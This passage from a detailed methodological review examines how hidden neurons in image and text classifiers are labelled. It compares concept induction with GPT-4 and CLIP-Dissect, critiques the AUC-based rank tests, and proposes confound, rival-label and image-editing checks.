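The journal article adds a study of which explanations people prefer. Dalal and colleagues used 45 pairs of image sets, with eight images of one kind of scene in each set. For each pair, they had three lists of seven concepts meant to describe how the first set differed from the second. One list came from people, one from GPT-4 and one from ECII, the concept induction program. Participants saw two lists at a time and chose the more accurate one.

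Excluding people who failed attention checks left 265 participants and 3,975 choices for each pairing. Participants preferred the human list to ECII's in 83% of cases and to GPT-4's in 69%, and they preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's in 63%.

The study involved no neurons, so it measures how well people think a description fits a group of images. This differs from how well the description predicts activations, but here GPT-4 leads on both. The article still keeps the earlier conclusion that concept induction is superior. Its remaining argument, which the test results neither support nor weaken, is that concept induction is more transparent. A reader can trace how ECII arrived at a label, while GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect are neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

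### A fairer comparison

A comparison on equal terms would need the following changes.

1. Give every method the same images to work from, and have each propose the same number of labels per neuron before anyone collects test pictures.
2. Collect the same number of target pictures for every label, from the same sources.
3. Test all the labels for a neuron against one shared non-target pool, without pictures that show any of those labels.
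4. Calculate the AUC for every active neuron, including those whose labels would fail the 80% screening.
5. Compare the methods neuron by neuron, and report the average difference in AUC with an interval from resampling the neurons.
6. Include a trivial method as a baseline, such as giving each neuron the name of whichever of the ten scene classes activates it most.

The baseline would help to show whether GPT-4's lead is meaningful. If scene names chosen in this simple way do as well as GPT-4's labels, then those labels add little to the list of classes the researchers already had. Concept induction could then still be the more useful method, because "open_fireplace, coffee_table" is more specific than "Living Room" when both are correct.

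### The transfer to SUN2012

Two studies from 2026 repeated the concept induction procedure on SUN2012 but did not test CLIP-Dissect or GPT-4. They therefore show whether the procedure works on other data, but not whether it beats those methods. The data also changed only modestly, since the ten scene classes are the same as in the ADE20K study except that snowy mountains replaced conference rooms.

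In March, Sen Sarma and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network that classified 92.7% of the validation images correctly. Of the 32 neurons with confirmed labels, 29 passed the rank test. The three that failed were neuron 28, labelled "cars", a neuron labelled "plant", and one of the two labelled "field". The researchers compare their 32 confirmed neurons with 19 on ADE20K, but 19 is the number that passed the rank test there. The equivalent comparison is 32 with 20 for confirmed neurons, or 29 with 19 for neurons that passed the test.

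For the August study of real and generated images, Sen Sarma and colleagues retrained the network and repeated the procedure. This time they confirmed 25 labels, and 24 passed. The label "skyscraper" failed for neuron 41, which fired on 80% of the skyscraper pictures and 69.92% of the others. The same label passed easily for neuron 43, which fired on 100% and 65.08%.

The test sets had only 20 pictures per label, because the March study retrieved up to 100 and kept 20% for the test. So every target rate in both studies' test tables is a multiple of 5%. The 80% target rate for neuron 41 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

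The non-target pool of 1,260 pictures amounts to 20 for each of the other 63 neurons. The pool is the same size even when several neurons share a label, which suggests that it includes pictures of the tested concept. In March, six confirmed neurons had the label "snowy_mountain", so about 100 of the non-target pictures for each of them probably showed snowy mountains. This would make the test slightly too strict.

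### What changed after retraining

Sen Sarma and colleagues describe the results of the two runs as closely aligned and attribute slight differences in the confirmed neurons to the retraining. The individual labels changed more than this suggests. Nineteen neuron numbers appear in both lists of confirmed neurons, but only six have exactly the same label in both: three with "snowy_mountain" and one each with "toilet", "skyscraper" and "cars". A few others have similar labels, such as "cars" and "car" for neuron 28. Some have unrelated labels, such as neuron 31, which went from "snowy_mountain" to "bidet", and neuron 58, which went from "snowy_mountain" to "desk".

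Even this much overlap is surprising. If the dense layer in each network starts from new random weights, neuron 31 in one network does not correspond to neuron 31 in the other. Lists of 32 and 25 neurons out of 64 would then share 12 or 13 numbers on average, and 19 or more only about once in 1,100 cases. The two networks probably started from the same or similar weights. If so, independently trained networks would agree less.

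For independent networks, it makes more sense to compare the lists of concepts than the neuron numbers. The March run confirmed 24 distinct labels and the August run confirmed 17. Only five appear in both: "snowy_mountain", "toilet", "skyscraper", "cars" and "bidet". A label that passes in one network may therefore not pass again after retraining. For example, "crosswalk" passed in March but is missing from the August list. New search results could also explain part of the change.

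### The transfer to text

*Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (Das, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) applied the same test to a network that sorts news reports into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The network is an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. It classified 90% of the test reports correctly, and its last dense layer also has 64 neurons.

For each neuron, Das and colleagues took the words most characteristic of the reports that activated it strongly, removed words that were also common in the weakly activating reports, and looked up the rest in WordNet, a database of word meanings. This method, which did not use concept induction, gave labels for 53 neurons, such as "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad". GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences with the concepts and 20 without them for each neuron. The researchers used half of each set for screening and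 half for the rank test.

The text reports 31 confirmed neurons, although the full table lists 32. Of these, 25 again reached 80% on the second set of sentences, and 23 of the 25 were significant. The two that were not significant both had the label "company, institution".

With ten sentences in each group, z cannot exceed 3.78 in size, and it reaches that value only if every target sentence activates the neuron more than every non-target sentence. Twenty of the 25 neurons have exactly this reported z-score, but the published activation rates show that it cannot be correct for 15 of them. Neuron 1, for instance, fired on eight of ten target sentences and one of ten non-target sentences. That non-target sentence must have activated the neuron more than the two target sentences that stayed below the threshold, so the true z must be smaller than 3.78 in size. Depending on the order of the other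 sentences, it lies between about 1.7 and 3.6 in size. At the lower end, the two-sided test would not be significant.

Most of the 25 labels also effectively name one of the four topics. Seven combine Iraq, Baghdad and Gaza, and seven others consist of words such as "league" and "activity". A neuron that responds to sports reports in general would pass the test with one of the sports labels, much as a neuron that responds to bathrooms passes with "Bathroom".

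## Rival labels, confounds and causal checks

When Dalal and colleagues tested three ranks of labels in 2023, 11 neurons passed the rank test with at least two differently worded labels. Some of these labels are only rewordings of each other, such as "road" and "route" for neuron 48, but others name quite different things. Neuron 43 passed for "central_reservation" (z = −5.94), the strip between the two directions of a highway, and also for "mountain" (z = −4.97). Neuron 54 passed for "skyscraper" (z = −7.60) and for "hedgerow, hedge" (z = −3.51).

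### Why two labels can both pass

Photographs of mountains and of highways often have open sky above a low horizon, and neuron 43 may respond to that shared feature.

Both labels may also belong to a broader concept. Neuron 3 passed for "night_table" and "pillow", which suggests the broader concept is bedrooms. Neuron 29 passed for "lid, soap_dispenser", "faucet, flusher" and "potty, flusher", which suggests bathrooms. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a neuron whose first candidate labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell". Their search then found "weightlifting", which scored higher, and produced "table-based exercise" as a summary. The summary scored lower than "weightlifting", but they think it captures the neuron's broader meaning.

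A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Neuron 54 may be an example, since skyscrapers and hedges have little in common. If so, both labels are correct but incomplete.

Finally, the non-target pictures may be too easy to tell from the targets. About half of the non-target pictures in both tests of neuron 43 came from searches for indoor things such as pillows and soap dispensers. If the neuron ranked every outdoor picture above every indoor one but did not distinguish among outdoor pictures, any outdoor label would have an AUC (the chance that a target picture outranks a non-target one) of about 0.75. The AUCs estimated from the published z-scores are 0.78 for "central_reservation" and 0.73 for "mountain", so a preference for outdoor scenes could account for most of both results.

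For neuron 54, the evidence for the label "hedgerow, hedge" looks weak when we compare the hedge pictures with the non-target pictures from the skyscraper test. Average activation was almost the same for both sets (1.63 for hedges and 1.61 for the non-targets). The hedge pictures activated the neuron more often (90% against 72%) but more weakly when they did (1.8 against 2.2 on average). The hedge label passed its own test, which used a different pool of non-target pictures, with an estimated AUC of only 0.63.

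New pictures could help to decide between these explanations. For neuron 43, a researcher could try the following.

| Possible reason | Pictures to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature, such as open sky | Mountains and highways with the sky cropped out; sky over the sea | Activation drops without the sky and is high over the sea |
| Broader concept, such as highways | Highways with no mountain and no central reservation | Activation is about as high as for the two labels |
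| Several unrelated things | Close-ups of each thing without its usual surroundings | Both close-ups give high activations, and the surroundings alone do not |
| Easy non-target pool | A new pool of outdoor pictures that show neither thing | The AUC of both labels falls to about 0.5 |

### Confounding in the crossing neuron

A confounder is something that tends to appear together with the concept and independently affects the neuron's activation. Roads are an obvious candidate for neuron 1, labeled "cross_walk", because nearly every picture of a crosswalk shows a road and most non-target pictures don't. Dalal and colleagues found that some non-target pictures with other road elements activated the neuron, while several computer-generated crosswalks did not.

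The next table uses invented activation rates to show how much a confounder can matter.

| | Road visible | No road visible |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 92% | 30% |
| No crosswalk | 85% | 12% |

If 98% of the target pictures and 23% of the non-target pictures show a road, the overall rates are 91% and 29%, the same as the 2023 paper reports for neuron 1. The gap is 62 points, but among pictures with a road, a crosswalk adds only 7 points. The published rates can't distinguish this neuron from one that detects crosswalks.

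The computer-generated pictures are harder to interpret. Of the 233 crosswalk pictures, 25 did not activate the neuron, and Dalal and colleagues show a few of these. They don't report how many of the other 208 were also computer-generated. If 100 of the 233 were computer-generated and included all 25 failures, three quarters of them would still have activated the neuron. A higher failure rate among computer-generated pictures would have two possible explanations. The neuron may depend on something that photographs of streets have and drawings lack, or it may detect crosswalks but only in the kind of picture the network was trained on.

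### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The label "crosswalk" is too narrow if neuron 1 responds to roads in general and too broad if it responds to crosswalks only in photographs, and both could be true.

A label that is too narrow passes easily, because it hardly lowers the AUC. Neuron 1's 627 non-target pictures include 103 of roads and central reservations. A perfect road detector would give 1 to those 103 and to all 47 crosswalk pictures, and 0 to the rest. Its AUC for the label "crosswalk" would be 1 − ½ × 103/627, or 0.92, which is higher than the 0.89 estimated for the real neuron. With ten times as many non-target pictures but the same 103 road pictures, the AUC would rise to 0.99.

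A label that is too broad is more likely to fail the 80% screening rule, since some of its target pictures don't activate the neuron. If only half of them do, and no non-target picture does, the label fails the screening but still has an AUC of 0.75. With 40 target and 600 non-target pictures, that AUC gives a z with an absolute value of 5.3, so the label would pass if the rank test were the only check.

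Whether such a label passes the screening depends on which images the search returns. Suppose a neuron fires on every skyscraper and on half of all other buildings. If 60% of the images found for "building" show skyscrapers, the target activation rate is 80% and the label passes.

### Sanity checks for the scores

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores for neuron explanations can detect labels of the wrong breadth. They started with neurons and the concepts that fit them best, in a dataset where they knew which inputs showed each concept, and made two changes to the annotations:

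- **Missing labels test.** They removed the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels test.** They added the concept to random other inputs until twice as many had it, which imitates a label that is too broad.

Both changes make the annotations a worse match for the neuron, so a good score should fall. A fall counted only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. It also had to pass the same tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

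The table shows the share of real neurons for which each score fell, averaged over eight settings with image and language models. Recall and precision have the same meanings here as in the Kansas State work. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms and call this table's AUC "inverse AUC".

| Score | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (target activation rate) | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
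| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and intersection over union also passed. Intersection over union always ranks labels in the same order as F1.

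The AUC and the difference in means both failed the missing labels test. When half the labels disappeared, the AUC fell for about half the neurons, which is roughly what chance would produce. The reason is clearest for a perfect neuron that fires on a share g of all images and on nothing else. After the removal, half of the images that fire it count as non-targets, and

AUC = 1 − g / [2 × (2 − g)].

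The AUC falls from 1 to 0.83 if the concept appears in half of all images, to 0.97 if it appears in one image in ten, and only to 0.9997 if it appears in one in a thousand. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 for any rare concept. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a label is broad enough, and so is a low p-value from the Mann–Whitney test, which depends on the same count of pairs.

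Oikarinen and colleagues tested the plain difference in means, while CoSy's version divides it by the standard deviation of the controls. Dividing makes the score only slightly more sensitive to missing labels. If a concept appears in one of every 1,000 images, removing half of its labels would lower the score from 6 to about 5.9.

Accuracy failed both tests. This also casts doubt on concept induction's coverage score, which is accuracy on the images with very high and very low activations.

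Random changes to the annotations are a crude model of real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried subclasses and superclasses from WordNet on a vision transformer. The AUC fell for 54% of neurons when the class was narrower, compared with 52% for random removal, and for 96% when it was broader. The AUC results therefore don't depend on the changes being random.

A score that fails a sanity check can still be useful. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose concept they knew and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Correlation did best on average (0.88), followed by F1 (0.81), recall (0.80), the AUC (0.76) and the difference in means (0.70). In one setting, a network trained to recognise features of birds, the AUC slightly beat correlation (0.896 against 0.888). The neurons in the experiment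 were mostly in final layers, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may differ.

The AUC also has an advantage with generated or downloaded pictures. Nobody has checked every non-target picture for the concept, so some pictures that show it are unmarked. These missing marks hardly affect the AUC, but F1 would wrongly penalise a correct neuron label whenever an unmarked picture of the concept activated the neuron.

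Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining recall and precision into an F1 score. The researcher measures recall with new pictures of the concept. To measure precision, the researcher takes the real images that activate the neuron most and has people judge how many show the concept. For the perfect road detector, "crosswalk" would have a recall of 1, but only 47 of the 150 pictures that activate the detector come from the crosswalk search, so its precision is 0.31 and its F1 is 0.48. Adding thousands of kitchen pictures to the pool would not change these scores.

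### Testing rival labels head to head

The first check is to compare the activations for two rival labels. Useful rivals include lower-ranked labels, labels from other methods, scene class names, and anything that stands out in the non-target images that activate the neuron.

For neuron 54, the researcher would compare the 39 skyscraper pictures with the 63 hedge pictures, after removing any that show both. A Mann–Whitney test is suitable, and it should be two-sided because either label could fit better. With these sample sizes, the AUC has to be at least 0.62 for a significant result at the 5% level. The published averages are clearly higher for skyscrapers (4.14) than for hedges (1.63). For neuron 43, they are 7.43 for central reservations and 5.26 for mountains.

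A label can lose to a rival and still describe part of a neuron's behaviour. If neuron 54 responds strongly to skyscrapers and weakly to hedges, "hedge" loses to "skyscraper" even though the neuron responds to both. The researcher should therefore also compare the images for each label with one shared pool of images that show neither skyscrapers nor hedges. If both labels pass, a combined label such as "skyscraper or hedge" may fit better. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that giving a neuron several labels can improve its score. The researcher needs to choose the winning label and estimate its AUC on separate images, or correct for the number of labels tested.

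### The cue without the concept, and the reverse

The next check separates the concept from the suspected cue. For neuron 1, this means finding real pictures for all four cells of the table of roads and crosswalks. Streets without a crosswalk are easy to find, but crosswalks without a street are rare. A close-up of the painted stripes, a crosswalk on a playground floor or a tabletop model would come close.

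The researcher then compares pictures within each column. If pictures with a road activate the neuron more when they also show a crosswalk, the road alone cannot explain why the label predicts activation. If pictures without a crosswalk activate it more when they show a road, the label is too narrow or the neuron uses roads as a cue.

Tests should also compare computer-generated pictures of crosswalks with computer-generated pictures of other things and with photographs of crosswalks. A neuron that doesn't respond to any computer-generated pictures has a different problem from one that responds to those of roads but not to those of crosswalks.

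This method works only if the researcher thinks of the right cue. Sorting pictures by road doesn't control for daylight, parked cars or camera height, any of which could differ between streets with and without crosswalks.

### Removing the object from the picture

Editing one feature of a photograph keeps the others nearly constant. The researcher uses an image editor to replace the crosswalk with plain asphalt, runs both versions through the network and compares the activations within each pair. The activation should drop if neuron 1 responds to crosswalks, but change little if it responds to roads, because the road is still there. *What is Missing?* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating a changed input as an intervention in a causal model of the network.

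Zaigrajew and colleagues tested neurons in a ResNet50 network trained on scenes by using a generative model to remove the object named in a neuron's label while preserving the rest of the picture. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the activation of the neuron with that label to nearly zero, and changing or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron.

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that their labels capture causes of the activations. The examples support this for those pictures, but they are weak evidence about the labels in general because the main text gives no average over neurons. A volcano can also fill much of a photograph, so removing it may change the whole scene. They report that the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible flaws. This made it unclear whether a bad result came from the label or from the edit, since a correct label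 can look wrong if part of the object remains. The flaws can also lower the activation themselves, which can make a wrong label look right.

Checking edited pictures before they reach the network can catch some of these problems. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check developed for models that answer questions about pictures. One program finds the object and another marks its outline, using the original picture if the edit removes the object and the edited picture if it adds one. An edit passes only if it changes enough inside the outline and little outside it. The same check would work for neurons, although a small change outside the outline can still affect an activation.

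An unrelated edit is also necessary as a control. For each photograph, the researcher makes a second copy in which the editor replaces something else of about the same size, such as a patch of pavement. The effect of the concept is then

(original − crosswalk removed) − (original − unrelated edit) = unrelated edit − crosswalk removed.

For example, if the activation is 5.0 for the original, 2.0 without the crosswalk and 4.4 after the unrelated edit, the effect is 2.4 (4.4 − 2.0) rather than 3.0 (5.0 − 2.0). Because the original cancels out, the signed-rank test compares only the two edited copies. Comparing the copies also helps with regression to the mean, which affects both if the researcher chose photographs that activated the neuron strongly.

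The reverse edit adds a crosswalk to a street that has none. A neuron may respond only when stripes and a street appear together. Removing either would then lower its activation, but stripes on a kitchen floor would not activate it. *What is Missing?* is about neurons that fire when a concept is absent. Removing the object would raise the activation of such a neuron.

### What the neuron does to the output

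These checks concern what makes a neuron fire. They don't show whether the network uses the neuron's activation to classify the image. Oikarinen and colleagues describe these as two functions, one from the input to the activation and one from the activation to the output, and suggest that a neuron may need a different explanation for each.

To study the second function, the researcher keeps the image the same and changes the activation, for instance by setting it to zero. If the neuron's layer feeds directly into the output layer, the result is easy to calculate:

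change in a class's score = weight × change in activation.

Suppose neuron 1 has a weight of 0.3 for "street" and a weight of 0 for "highway". Reducing its activation from 4.2 to 0 lowers the score for "street" by 1.26. If softmax converts the scores into probabilities, as is usual, the odds of "street" against "highway" fall to about 28% of their previous value (e^−1.26).

This would show that the neuron matters for recognising streets, but not whether it detects crosswalks or roads, because the calculation is the same for both labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes this criticism of intervention studies in general. They usually examine the link between a neuron and the network's final decision, so they can't establish which concept the neuron encodes.

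A neuron may detect its concept even if setting it to zero leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, three neurons in the 2023 network have confirmed labels that include "skyscraper". Setting one of them to zero may change little because the other two still fire.

In an example from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), adding a concept changed a network's predicted class, while removing another did not. The concepts were directions in a layer's activations, each a combination of many neurons, rather than single neurons. The network classified a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. In two separate trials, the researchers first removed one concept from parts of the image's internal representation and then added another. The removal did not change the predicted class in either trial. The addition changed it to "apartment-building-outdoor"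 with 22% confidence in one trial and to "runway" with 57% in the other. This is a single photograph, and the predicted class can stay the same even when confidence changes greatly.

### When a partial label is good enough

Few labels would pass all of these checks, but a label can be useful without doing so. Dalal and colleagues argue that a neuron's activation rates on target and non-target images indicate how much to trust a detection. They contrast neuron 16 ("mountain, bushes") with neuron 29 ("lid, soap_dispenser"). Both fired on all their target images, but neuron 16 fired on 25% of the non-target images and neuron 29 on 80%.

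For a concept of a given frequency, the reliability of a detection depends on the ratio of the target rate to the non-target rate. The ratio is 3.9 for neuron 16 and only 1.2 for neuron 29. A user who knows these ratios can treat "mountain, bushes" as a useful hint and mostly ignore "lid, soap_dispenser", even if neither label is exactly right.

The stated error rates have to come from the kind of pictures the label will be used on. For neuron 1, the ratio is 3.2 with the 2023 pool, which is half household objects, and that is good enough for sorting streets from kitchens. Among pictures with a road, the ratio would be only 1.08 in the invented example (92% against 85%). To find out whether a driving system has noticed a crosswalk, an engineer would need the rate for streets without one, which the 2023 paper does not report.
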